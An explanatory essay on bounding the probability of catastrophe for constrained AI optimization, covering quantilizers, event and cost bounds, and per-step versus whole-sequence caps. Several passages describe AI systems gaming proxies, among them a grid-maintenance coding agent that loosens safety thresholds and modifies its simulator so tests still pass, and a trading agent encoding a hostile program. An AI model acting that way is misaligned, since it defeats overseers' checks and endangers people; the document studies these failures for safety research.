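# Bounding the probability of catastrophe instead of expected utility when optimization is constrained

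## The objection, the reply and the inequality behind it

Bounding the probability of catastrophe is an approach to AI safety that limits the chance of an AI system causing an unacceptable outcome, however bad that outcome is. It applies to systems whose behaviour must stay close to some reference behaviour, usually what humans would do in the same position. Critics of such systems point out that a tiny departure from human behaviour can do enormous harm, so staying close does not limit the average harm. Defenders can answer that it may still limit the chance of disaster. Both points are correct, and how reassuring the answer is depends on numbers that vary widely between systems such as chatbots and aircraft software.

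### Proxy objectives and base distributions

An AI system that learns by trial and error learns to raise a score. The score is nearly always a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that matches what people want only imperfectly, because nobody can write down everything that people want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling past the same boost, never finishing the race. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true aim was short commutes, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimized average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic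 on the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The link between speed and commute time held for the things human drivers do, which do not include parking across an on-ramp. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this pattern extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The proxy may look fine under weak optimization, but strong optimization takes the system outside the range of behaviour in which the proxy was related to the goal, often with little warning.

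Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that failures like a boat going in circles stop being harmless once systems are capable enough. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. This improves its score but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

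Anyone who spots a loophole like this can usually close it, but Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about closing all of them in advance. For a very capable agent, a safe objective must contain an amount of information about people's preferences that grows roughly as the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome times the number of safe outcomes the designer must list. The designer must list many because most will turn out to be unattainable. They suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other, which is far from how preferences work. A second version groups outcomes into clusters of equal value, and they argue that the requirement is still prohibitive.

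In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe, such as wrecking a power grid, takes competence. This suggests keeping the system near some known behaviour and letting it optimize only a little. They prove that, under a mild condition, weak enough optimization of a suitable proxy gives a better expected result than the starting point. Their starting point, though, is a policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions) chosen without knowledge of the world, like an untrained neural network. Most proposals instead start from human behaviour, which is far more useful to imitate but less safe, because people are competent enough to cause a catastrophe occasionally.

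The *base distribution* is the reference distribution over actions that the system must stay close to, such as the probabilities with which a human would choose each action. A *constrained policy* pursues a proxy objective subject to a limit on its departure from the base distribution. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top fraction of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives an example of what the constraint is for. A system with the goal of lowering cancer rates could do so by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. This plan scores well on the proxy, but hardly any human would carry it out, so it has almost no weight in the base distribution and a constrained system is unlikely to choose it.

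### Why closeness does not limit losses

Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 5.0 milligrams of a drug and writes 50. The two prescriptions differ only by a decimal point, but the second may kill the patient. A rule that the system must write something similar to what a careful doctor would write allows both.

The difficulty remains if we measure closeness by probabilities instead of pen strokes. Suppose careful doctors make this slip once in a million prescriptions and an AI system makes it ten times in a million. The two behave almost identically, and an auditor would have to read about 100,000 of the system's prescriptions, on average, to find one slip. But the expected loss per decision has risen by nine millionths of the loss from a slip. If an equally frequent slip killed a billion people, the increase would be 9,000 lives per decision. However small the departure from the base distribution,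 a large enough loss would make the expected loss intolerable.

One answer would be to put a ceiling on the loss itself. Marklund and colleagues do so by assumption, since every outcome in their model has a value between −1 and 1. Outside a model, such a ceiling is hard to find. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about the structure of a problem fattens the tail of the forecast, even after people have learned what they can from data. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. With a heavy enough tail the average loss is infinite, and even with a much lighter one, a few outcomes that nobody has ever observed can dominate the average. Taylor's result for quantilizers, as MIRI reports it, is that choosing from the top 10% of the base distribution gives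 an expected loss at most ten times that of the base distribution. This limit is relative, so nobody can put a figure on it without knowing the expected loss from human behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the problem can build up over many steps. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy decides how much insulin to give, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The optimized policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy, so the two look alike at any single moment, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, in general, almost none of the penalties on differences between action probabilities can guarantee anything about the true objective. In the glucose simulator, policies trained with such penalties did no better than the base policy.

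A penalty on differences in the states that the two policies reach worked better there. It counts unusual glucose levels as a departure even when each dose looks ordinary. But this kind of penalty does not work in every setting. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any strength of it would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe but unimproved policy and one that exploited the proxy. The test used small grid-based environments, with ten training runs in each, and in many cases no strength produced that ranking.

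### Counting catastrophes instead of weighing them

The reply is to accept all of this about expected loss and bound the probability of catastrophe instead. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so harmful that even one occurrence is unacceptable. He judges a learning algorithm by the probability that it fails catastrophically and the reward it earns if it does not, without converting one into the other. Here, *catastrophe* similarly means any outcome that people have specified as unacceptable, and these outcomes are not ranked by severity. Christiano's definition is narrower because it counts only failures in which the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could reasonably have been expected to handle.

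Demski and Garrabrant use a heap of apples, one of them rotten, to illustrate why frequency is easier to control. A person who picks at random will very likely get a good apple without inspecting any of them. A person who picks the apple that scores highest on a flawed test may get the rotten one every time. Picking at random from the best-scoring 1% of a large heap falls between the two, and makes getting the rotten apple at most 100 times as likely as picking at random from the whole heap.

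The general argument needs two numbers. The *base rate*, written ε, is the probability of catastrophe when actions come from the base distribution, per decision unless stated otherwise. The *amplification cap*, written m, is the largest factor by which the constrained policy may raise the probability of any action above its base probability. For a quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q, m is 1/q, as Carey shows. Write b(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and π(a) for its probability under the constrained policy, and suppose for the moment that each action either causes a catastrophe or does not. Let C be the set of actions that do. Then:

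1. For every action a, π(a) ≤ m × b(a).
2. Adding up both sides over the actions in C gives π(C) ≤ m × b(C).
3. Since b(C) is the base rate, P(catastrophe) ≤ mε.

The last line is the *event bound*. In the prescription example, ε is one in a million, so a system with a cap of 10 makes the slip at most ten times in a million. The bound follows from a general result that van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. The largest ratio between two distributions over all events equals the largest ratio over single outcomes, so the cap applies to every choice of C. This holds for both finite and continuous sets of actions, though in the continuous case the largest ratio over single outcomes ignores any set of outcomes with total probability zero. The logarithm of this largest ratio is the Rényi divergence of order infinity. Computer scientists use it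 to define differential privacy, which, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains, limits how much changing one entry in a dataset can shift the probability of any output.

The cap has to be on ratios. A rule that only limited the system to differing from humans on one decision in a thousand would let it cause a catastrophe once in a thousand decisions, even if humans never would. A cap on ratios prevents this because m times zero is zero. But it also rules out every harmless or brilliant action that the base distribution never contains. Chatbot developers commonly limit KL divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own actions and so allows a few actions to exceed any given ratio.

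### Actions with uncertain consequences

Few actions cause a catastrophe for certain. Let k(a) be the probability that action a leads to one, and let ε now be the probability of catastrophe under the base distribution, which is the sum of b(a) × k(a) over all actions. Under the constrained policy, the probability is the sum of π(a) × k(a). Each term in this sum is at most m times the matching term in the first, so the total is at most mε, as before. Van Erven and Harremoës also give the general result that passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the largest ratio between them.

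The phrase "the same" is justified only if an action has the same consequences whoever takes it. This assumption can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose doctors read patients' charts and prescribe 50 milligrams to the 1% who need it. A system that prescribes 50 milligrams to a random 1% of patients matches the doctors' overall rate, so m appears to be 1, but it harms patients whom the doctors would not have harmed. The cap therefore has to hold within each situation, given everything the human would have known. People may also react differently to a message if they know a machine wrote it, which would change k(a).

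Neither derivation uses the severity of outcomes. The derivations involve the probabilities b(a), π(a) and k(a), the cap m, and a specified set of outcomes. If every catastrophe in the set became a thousand times worse, any bound on expected loss would grow a thousandfold, but mε would not change. Heavy tails do not affect it either, because an event counts once however extreme it is. The bound also does not favour a policy whose failures are the milder ones in the set, and it does not cover harms outside the set.

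Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, built a working method on the same kind of cap. The user states a tolerable rate of violations. The algorithm then uses records of a safe policy's behaviour to decide how far a more ambitious policy may raise the probability of any action. When each action either violates the constraint or does not, the expected loss in their guarantee is the probability of a violation. In experiments on designing biological sequences, a moderate cap even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The guarantee assumes that the world responds to a given action as it did before. The method's reliance on the safe policy's records helps most when violations are common enough to appear in them, whereas a catastrophe in Christiano's sense should not appear in any records.

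### From one decision to many

A deployed system makes many decisions, and a probability that is negligible for one may not be negligible for a million. Let N be the number of decisions over a stated period, and let the *tolerated risk*, R, be the total probability of catastrophe that decision-makers accept over that period. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the constraint is good enough if

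mNε ≤ R.

If a system with a cap of 10 makes a million decisions and the tolerated risk is 1%, the base rate must be no more than one in a billion per decision. At that rate, people making the same decisions would cause a catastrophe with probability of at most 0.1%. The base distribution has to be safer than the tolerance by a factor of m, here 10, because the constrained policy may raise the risk by that full factor.

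Applying the condition to a real system requires determining m, estimating ε, and checking whether mNε is below R. The designer of a quantilizer sets m directly, whereas under a limit on KL divergence somebody has to work out what the limit implies for rare events. Nobody can set ε in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant asked where a quantilizer's trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its errors. Human behaviour can serve as that distribution, but its errors can be estimated only where people have kept track of how often it goes badly wrong. Whoever bears the risk or answers for it chooses R.

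Multiplying by N also assumes that ε remains the right base rate at every decision, including in situations that the system's earlier choices created, and that catastrophes come from single decisions rather than from patterns across many. In the insulin simulator, no single dose was far from normal, and the sequence of doses caused the harm.

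## One message chosen from the top of a human distribution

The event bound is easiest to apply to a system that makes a single decision, because N is 1 and harm cannot build up over a series of choices. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant asks an AI assistant how to clear a fault, and the assistant replies with one message. The base distribution gives the probability of each message that an experienced engineer might send. The proxy objective is a score that predicts how well the advice will work. The catastrophe is a gas release that kills at least 1,000 people because the operator followed the advice. The assistant picks its message at random from the best-scoring 1% of the base distribution.

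### How a quantilizer chooses

This assistant is a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Carey gives the exact definition, following Jessica Taylor's original paper. Sort the possible messages by proxy score, best first, and add up their base probabilities down the list until the total reaches q. Every message above that point gets its base probability divided by q. The message that takes the total to q gets whatever probability is left, and the messages below it get none. Here is an invented example with only four possible messages:

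| Message | Proxy score | Base probability | Probability with q = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 100 |
| B | 8 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 100 |
| C | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 5 | 0.793 | 0 | 0 |

The top 1% means 1% of the engineer's probability, not 1% of the distinct messages. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the engineer. As q shrinks towards zero, it ends up sending only the best-scoring message the engineer could conceivably have sent.

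GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But for a single message, a close approximation is easy to build if a model can imitate the engineer. The system draws 10,000 messages from the model, scores them, and sends one of the best 100 at random. A message with probability b(a) appears 10,000 × b(a) times on average, and the system sends any given copy with a probability of at most 1 in 100, so the cap of 100 holds exactly. Drawing 100 messages and sending the best one, a common method called best-of-n sampling, has the same cap for the same reason. Both caps are relative to the model, so they are only as good as its imitation of the engineer.

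### The cost bound

Taylor's limit on expected loss holds for any kind of harm. Let c(a) be the harm that message a does, in any unit, with c(a) never below zero. Then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The proof is the same as for the event bound, except that each message's probabilities are first multiplied by c(a). The designer does not need to know c. But the costs must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

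The event bound is the special case in which c(a) is 1 if the message causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. If consequences are uncertain, c(a) is the probability k(a) that the message leads to a catastrophe. Suppose the engineer would send a catastrophic message once in 100 million times, so ε = 10⁻⁸. With q = 0.01, the probability that the assistant causes a catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁸ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

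A bound on the probability of every event also gives a bound on expected cost. Expected cost is the area under a curve that gives, for each level t, the probability that the cost exceeds t, so if selection multiplies each of those probabilities by at most 100, it multiplies the expected cost by at most 100. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, also go from events to costs, but for a different kind of system. They combine several generative models, some of which may be malicious, by favouring outputs to which enough of the models give similar probabilities, and abstaining if no acceptable output turns up. The probability of an unsafe output is then at most a fixed multiple, chosen by the user, of the average probability for the safest few models. This holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, and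 they note that it extends to bounded non-negative costs. They think the multiple is tolerable for deliberate misbehaviour because safe models should be extremely unlikely to attempt it, which in the terms used here means they assume ε is tiny.

The bound also covers indirect harm. The assistant might send the operator a control program that pursues the proxy without limit. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer will avoid this kind of delegation if it is bizarre under the base distribution, but Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to build quantilizers when it builds other agents. For a single message, both points depend on how often the engineer would send such a program, since the assistant does so at most 100 times as often.

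Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. If a policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's for every non-negative cost function, this holds for the function that is 1 for message a and 0 for all others, so π(a) ≤ b(a)/q. The same argument applies to every message. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this cap because it gives the best-scoring message the most probability allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

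The randomness is essential because any particular 200-word message might have a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a system certain to send it would raise that probability by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, even if the message looked ordinary. Carey points out that this undermines a common compromise, in which a system maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy score and a measure of similarity to human demonstrations. If the system settles on one action, this factor has no useful cap, and with continuous actions it is infinite.

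### When selection raises the risk by the full factor

The assistant's risk depends on how the catastrophic messages score. If they all score above the cut-off for the top 1%, each becomes 100 times as likely, and the probability of catastrophe is exactly ε/q, or one in a million. If their scores are distributed like those of other messages, the probability stays at about 10⁻⁸. If they all score below the cut-off, the probability is zero.

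There is some reason to fear the first case. Telling the operator to bypass a safety interlock may be the quickest way to clear the fault, so a score that predicts quick repairs would favour that dangerous advice. Demski and Garrabrant compare the quantilizer's setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk of a failure that may be sudden. If catastrophic messages score highest, the probability of catastrophe doubles each time the designer halves q. It is one in a million at q = 0.01 and would reach certainty at q = 10⁻⁸, with the last three halvings raising it from one in eight to one.

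Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the same problem in systems that discard answers a safety filter rejects and then pick the highest-scoring answer left. If a share ε of answers in the base distribution are unsafe, and these all pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer, the best of n samples is unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 10⁻⁸, this probability is just under one in a million for 100 samples and about 95% for 300 million. They also prove that this can happen even when the filter and the score are both very accurate on average. The typical error of each can shrink in proportion to the square root of ε, and a search of a few times 1/ε samples will still probably select an unsafe answer. Average accuracy on ordinary messages is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize hard.

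Their experiments with language models were less alarming. They drew 256 answers to each of 714 test prompts written to elicit harmful replies, and had a separate classifier judge which answers were unsafe. Among the selected answers, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When a different scoring model ranked the same answers, with the same filter and the same cap of 256, the share was only 6.8%. At a base rate of 9.1%, a cap of 256 guarantees nothing, because the product of the two is far above 1. Gentler selection was less safe with the second scoring model, where a method that deliberately stays close to the filtered answers gave an unsafe share of 8.7%.

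A cap therefore protects against a bad ranking, but it may reduce safety somewhat if the ranking is good. The protection seems worth having for the chemical plant, because nobody can check how a score ranks messages that almost never occur.

### Gains and losses that cancel

The cost bound counts only harm, and MIRI reports that Taylor found a weakness in this. Quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Butterfly effects could make this the normal case. Any message slightly changes the operator's afternoon, which changes when they go home and whom they meet, and may change who is alive in a few decades. Some of these effects will be enormously good and others enormously bad, and a capable enough predictor might be able to tell which.

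Suppose half of the engineer's possible messages lead to a distant benefit of 1,000 units and the other half to a distant loss of 1,000, so the average is zero. If selection happened to pick only from the harmful half, the assistant's average would be −1,000. The cost bound allows this because the engineer's expected cost, which counts only losses, was already 500.

If the proxy is unrelated to the distant effects, selection should roughly preserve their balance. The danger is that whatever makes a message score well also pushes its distant effects in one direction. I don't expect this with repair advice, but the bound does not rule it out.

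Carey made the problem precise by splitting the true value of an action into its proxy score and a hidden reward, which covers everything the designer left out. Carey assumes that the demonstrators' average hidden reward is no lower than −h, on the grounds that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still show it in their behaviour. The guarantees then depend on how large the hidden reward can be in each direction:

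- If the hidden reward is never positive, so that the proxy can only overestimate, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus h/q. For a suitable q, this is the best guarantee that any policy can have. With h = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the hidden loss is at most 0.1, so the guarantee beats that of imitation if selection raises the expected score by more than 0.099.
- If the hidden reward has a floor but no ceiling, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation, and a quantilizer in between does worse.
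- If it has neither, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The expected value of every other policy can be arbitrarily bad.

Two messages are enough to prove the last result. Any policy that differs from the base distribution must send some message more often and another less often. Suppose the engineer sends messages A and B 1% of the time each, while the assistant sends A 1.1% of the time and B 0.9%. Suppose also that A has a hidden loss of L and B a hidden gain of L. These cancel for the engineer, but the assistant's average is −0.002L. L can be arbitrarily large, so a cap of 1.1 does not limit the assistant's expected loss.

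Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers beat pure optimization of the proxy in all three, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. In pinball, the only task where the hidden reward could not be positive and the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers and relied on a limited number of human demonstrations.

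The event bound still holds in the two-message construction because gains don't offset catastrophes when only the probability of catastrophe is measured. If A causes a catastrophe, the assistant causes one 1.1% of the time instead of 1%, whatever the value of L. Counting catastrophes is equivalent to giving each one a reward of −1 and everything else a reward of 0, so the hidden reward is never positive and B's benefit is ignored. That is reasonable for someone who thinks no benefit can justify a catastrophe, but arbitrary for someone who thinks B's benefit makes up for A.

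The bound is useful only if ε, the chance that an ordinary message ends in disaster, is small. With a cap of 100, the bound reaches 100% once ε reaches 1%, and then it rules nothing out. Butterfly effects can push ε that high if the definition of catastrophe includes remote consequences. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a major war this century, whatever the engineer writes. Counting every later war as a catastrophe makes ε 30%. Counting only wars that would not have happened without the message may not lower ε enough. If the message changes later events so much that the outcomes with and without it are independent, the chance of a war with it and no war without it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, which is still far above 1%.

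So the definition must cover only harm that occurs by a foreseeable route, like the gas release. The distant effects still exist, and the argument for ignoring them is that the proxy is probably unrelated to them. That assumption is separate from the cap.

### Probability or expected loss

Someone who cares about expected utility will object that a probability leaves out most of what matters. Two assistants might each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but one would kill 1,000 people and the other 50,000. The event bound does not distinguish between them. It also depends on the death toll that counts as a catastrophe. If the threshold is 1,000, an accident that kills 999 people does not count, and selection could make such accidents 100 times as likely without changing the reported figure.

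The second complaint has a partial answer, which is to draw many lines. The cap applies to every event, so the probability of a loss of at least x is at most m times its base probability for every x at once. The table gives invented figures for a system that could do more damage than one chemical plant can, again with a cap of 100:

| Deaths | Base probability | Bound after selection | Minimum deaths × bound |
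|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| At least 1 million | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| At least 1 billion | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |

People could set a separate tolerance for each row. But the values in the last column rise as the events get rarer, so someone who looked only at the first row would miss most of the expected deaths.

Under a cap of 1/q, the worst possible expected loss is exactly the average loss in the worst q fraction of the base distribution. The most harmful policy would give the worst messages their full allowance of probability until the total reached 1, which amounts to sampling from that fraction. Financial analysts call this quantity conditional value at risk. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) states the same result for uncertain states of the world instead of messages. Simeone distinguishes it from ordinary value at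 risk, the result that a decision-maker can count on with a given probability, because value at risk limits how often failures happen but doesn't measure how bad they are.

In the chemical plant, suppose one message in 100 million kills 1,000 people and the rest do no harm. The engineer's expected toll is 0.00001 deaths per message. The worst 1% of messages includes all the lethal ones, so its average toll is 0.001 deaths, and no policy with a cap of 100 can have a higher expected toll. This average is more informative than the event bound, so it is the better choice when people can estimate it. Often they cannot, because the average depends on the size of losses that nobody has seen, and a heavy enough tail makes it infinite for every q.

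If no catastrophe can cause a loss greater than M, bounding the probability of catastrophe also bounds the expected loss from catastrophes, which is at most mεM. If the town around the plant has 50,000 people and the gas cannot spread beyond it, the expected toll from catastrophes is at most 0.05 deaths per message. Two policies with the same probability of catastrophe can then differ in this expected toll by at most a factor of 50, because every catastrophe kills between 1,000 and 50,000 people.

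If human extinction is the only outcome in the catastrophe set, severity does not vary within the set, so ranking policies by their probability of catastrophe gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss from extinction. People do not have to agree on how bad extinction would be, or on whether to count the generations who would never be born, because whatever value they choose multiplies every policy's probability equally. They do have to roughly agree on that value when they weigh the risk against a benefit, because the tolerated risk R depends on it. Anyone who thinks that some futures, such as one of permanent mass suffering, would be worse than extinction will not accept extinction as the worst possible outcome.

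### The price of a reliable success

An assistant that never replied would cause no catastrophes, so the risk has to be judged against how well the assistant does its job. Let u be the frequency with which the base distribution succeeds, here the share of the engineer's messages that would clear the fault. Success is an event like any other, so the cap limits it too:

P(success) ≤ mu.

To succeed almost every time, the assistant needs a cap m of at least about 1/u. At m = 1/u, the event bound is ε/u. If the engineer clears this fault once in 100 attempts, the cap must be about 100 and the bound is one in a million. If the engineer clears it once in a million attempts, the cap must be about a million and the bound rises to 1%, even though the engineer is no more dangerous.

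The ratio ε/u is the expected number of catastrophes if the operator kept asking engineers for fresh advice, and following it, until something worked. This would take 1/u attempts on average, each with probability ε of catastrophe. A quantilizer with q = u has a risk of at most ε/u, and may have much less. If its proxy identified successful messages perfectly, it would draw only from those, and its risk would be the share of them that are also catastrophic. That share equals ε/u only if every catastrophic message also counts as a success.

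One can also start from the tolerated risk, R, and work back to the cap, as Prinster and colleagues do. For a single message, the event bound allows a cap of up to R/ε, while reliable success needs a cap of at least 1/u. A cap can meet both conditions only if ε/u is no more than R. If ε/u is larger, any cap for which the bound guarantees the tolerated risk limits the success rate to at most uR/ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, u = 10⁻⁶ and a tolerated risk of one in a million, that is at most one success in 10,000 attempts.

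The bound weakens quickly as tasks get harder. If a repair depends on ten independent insights, and the engineer has a one-in-ten chance of each, u is 10⁻¹⁰. That is 100 times smaller than ε, so a cap large enough for reliable success gives no bound on catastrophe. A better base distribution can help by raising u or lowering ε. Giving the engineer the plant's manuals and a day to think might make success ten times as likely. If this added no danger, it would lower ε/u as much as making the engineer ten times as careful.

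## A trading agent that makes a million small decisions

An agent that acts repeatedly can cause harm through the combination of its actions, even if each action is ordinary. Jessica Taylor gave an extreme example. An AI system trades shares in Google, and every minute it either buys one share or sells one. The base distribution picks between the two with a fair coin. Another computer records each choice, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale. After a million minutes, or nearly two years, that computer runs the file as a program. If the agent chooses its trades so that the file contains the code of a hostile AI, the computer will run that AI.

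### How small caps multiply

A *per-step cap* limits the ratio between the agent's probability and the base's at each decision. A *whole-sequence cap* limits the same ratio for the whole series of decisions. With a fair coin as the base, a per-step cap of 2 limits nothing, because 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the agent may choose either trade with certainty. The coin produces any particular series of a million trades with probability 1/2^1,000,000, or about 10^−301,030. An agent that is certain to produce that series makes it 2^1,000,000 times more likely than the coin does, without exceeding the per-step cap.

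The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the world's responses. The responses have the same probabilities whoever is trading, so they cancel, and the ratio for the whole history is the product of the ratios at each step. In general, then, a per-step cap of m allows a ratio of up to m^N over N steps.

Taylor points out that harm may not add up trade by trade, so this agent could be far more than twice as dangerous as the coin. Taylor does not expect an agent that quantilizes each trade independently to write the program, because writing the next bit of hostile code does not raise that minute's profit. But the per-step cap does not rule it out, and an agent that planned ahead might find that running the program improved its score.

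A little randomness at every step protects well against long patterns but much less against short ones. If the agent makes its intended trade with probability 95%, which corresponds to a per-step cap of 1.9, it writes a million-bit program without an error with probability 0.95^1,000,000, or about 10^−22,276. It would write a 100-bit program correctly 0.6% of the time, while the coin would do so less than once in 10^30 attempts.

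Taylor also gives a small example with two games. In each, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that many points. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 can treat the games separately, picking each number from the top eighth of the range, or it can rank pairs of numbers by their total and pick from the top eighth of pairs.

| Method | Pairs it can choose | Cap on the pair | Average total |
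|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | All pairs | 1 | 1.00 |
| Each game separately | Both numbers at least 0.875 | 64 | 1.88 |
| Both games together | Total at least 1.5 | 8 | 1.67 |

Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 attempts. Treating the games together raises the frequency to one in eight, and treating them separately makes harm certain. If each game does its own harm and the amounts add, either method causes at most eight times the base distribution's expected harm. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games, and the multiplication of risk across games treated separately is one way this can happen.

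### When risks add up

Many dangers come from single decisions, such as a trader typing six extra zeros into an order. Suppose that from every history the agent can reach, the base's next decision has at most an ε probability of causing a catastrophe. Under a per-step cap of m, the total probability of catastrophe over N decisions is then at most mNε, even if the decisions are not independent. With m = 2, a million decisions and ε = 10⁻⁹, this bound is 0.2%. With ε = 10⁻⁶ it is 2, which tells us nothing because a probability is never more than 1.

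*CENTRY* (2026) applies the same addition in reverse, dividing an acceptable total probability of failure equally among all future steps and three components of risk. Equal shares are easy to implement but may be inefficient, because someone who knows which steps are dangerous could give those steps a larger share.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) has a result in the opposite direction. If every safety-critical opportunity carries at least some fixed risk, the chance of at least one violation approaches 100% exponentially as opportunities accumulate. A risk of two in a million per opportunity becomes an 86% chance over a million opportunities. N here counts only opportunities to do serious harm, which may be far fewer than the agent's actions.

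The stock trader violates the condition about every history, so it does not contradict the bound of mNε. After 999,999 trades that match the hostile program, the next coin flip has a 50% chance of completing the program, so ε from that history is one half. Someone who studied coin-flipping traders would never see that history, so they would estimate ε at practically zero.

More ordinary harms can also come from a pattern of actions. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* notes that individually permitted actions can combine into an unacceptable state. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit. The vehicle need not be unsafe at any single moment, so the paper's method labels whole trajectories, rather than individual states, as safe or unsafe.

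### Histories that the base never visits

An agent can also drift out of the base's usual histories without planning or a hidden program. Suppose the trader sells with probability 51% each minute instead of the coin's 50%. The per-step cap is only 1.02, and an auditor would need thousands of trades to notice the difference. After a million minutes, the coin's purchases and sales usually differ by less than 2,000 shares, but the agent has sold about 20,000 more shares than it has bought. The coin would reach a position that extreme less than once in 10^88 attempts.

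If a position that large could bankrupt the firm, the next trade is far more dangerous than any trade the coin made. Records of the coin's trades contain no evidence about this danger, so an ε estimated from them no longer applies. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the failure in the insulin simulator the same way: a small change in the action probabilities at a single state can greatly increase the chance of reaching bad states.

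This is a serious weakness of per-step caps for real agents. The bound requires the hazard in every situation the agent gets into, but people can usually estimate it only in situations people get into.

### Capping the whole sequence

One remedy is to treat the complete run as a single choice. Let W be the whole-sequence cap, and let the base cause a catastrophe at some point during a run with probability ε_run. Then

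P(catastrophe during the run) ≤ W × ε_run.

This is the event bound applied to complete histories instead of single actions. It covers hidden programs, slow drift and single bad trades, and it doesn't require knowing the hazard in situations that the base rarely reaches. But it does require estimating the risk of a complete run, and two years of trading give only one observation of a run, even though they give a million observations of single trades.

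In a task with many steps, the "action" a quantilizer chooses has to be a whole policy, so Carey ranked complete demonstrations by total proxy score and trained networks to imitate the best. The pinball task had 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was fewer than four games. The networks learned to copy individual moves, and their training did not enforce a cap on the whole game.

A tight cap on the whole sequence greatly reduces performance. Suppose that in every minute one trade gains a dollar and the other loses a dollar, and the agent knows which is which. With a per-step cap of 2, it always makes the better trade and earns $1,000,000. Choosing by coin flip earns nothing on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of complete runs, so that W = 100, makes the better trade in 50.13% of minutes and earns about $2,700.

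The gain is so small because luck averages out over a million trades, which leaves even the best 1% of runs only slightly better than the typical run. *when to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing has an advantage over imitation when some fairly common actions score much better than average. When a long task is made up of many independent decisions, hardly any complete runs score that far above average. To make the better trade 51% of the time, the trader would need W to be about 10^88.

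A cap of 10^88 is useless against some catastrophes but not others. If the base has a 0.1% chance per run of making a ruinous typing error, the cap provides no protection. But the coin writes a particular million-bit program with probability 10^−301,030, which is still negligible when multiplied by 10^88. A designer could therefore set a tight per-step cap against single dangerous trades and a loose whole-sequence cap against long patterns, and add the two bounds. This combination would still fail against patterns that depend on fewer than about 300 trades, and it would allow the drift to 20,000 shares.

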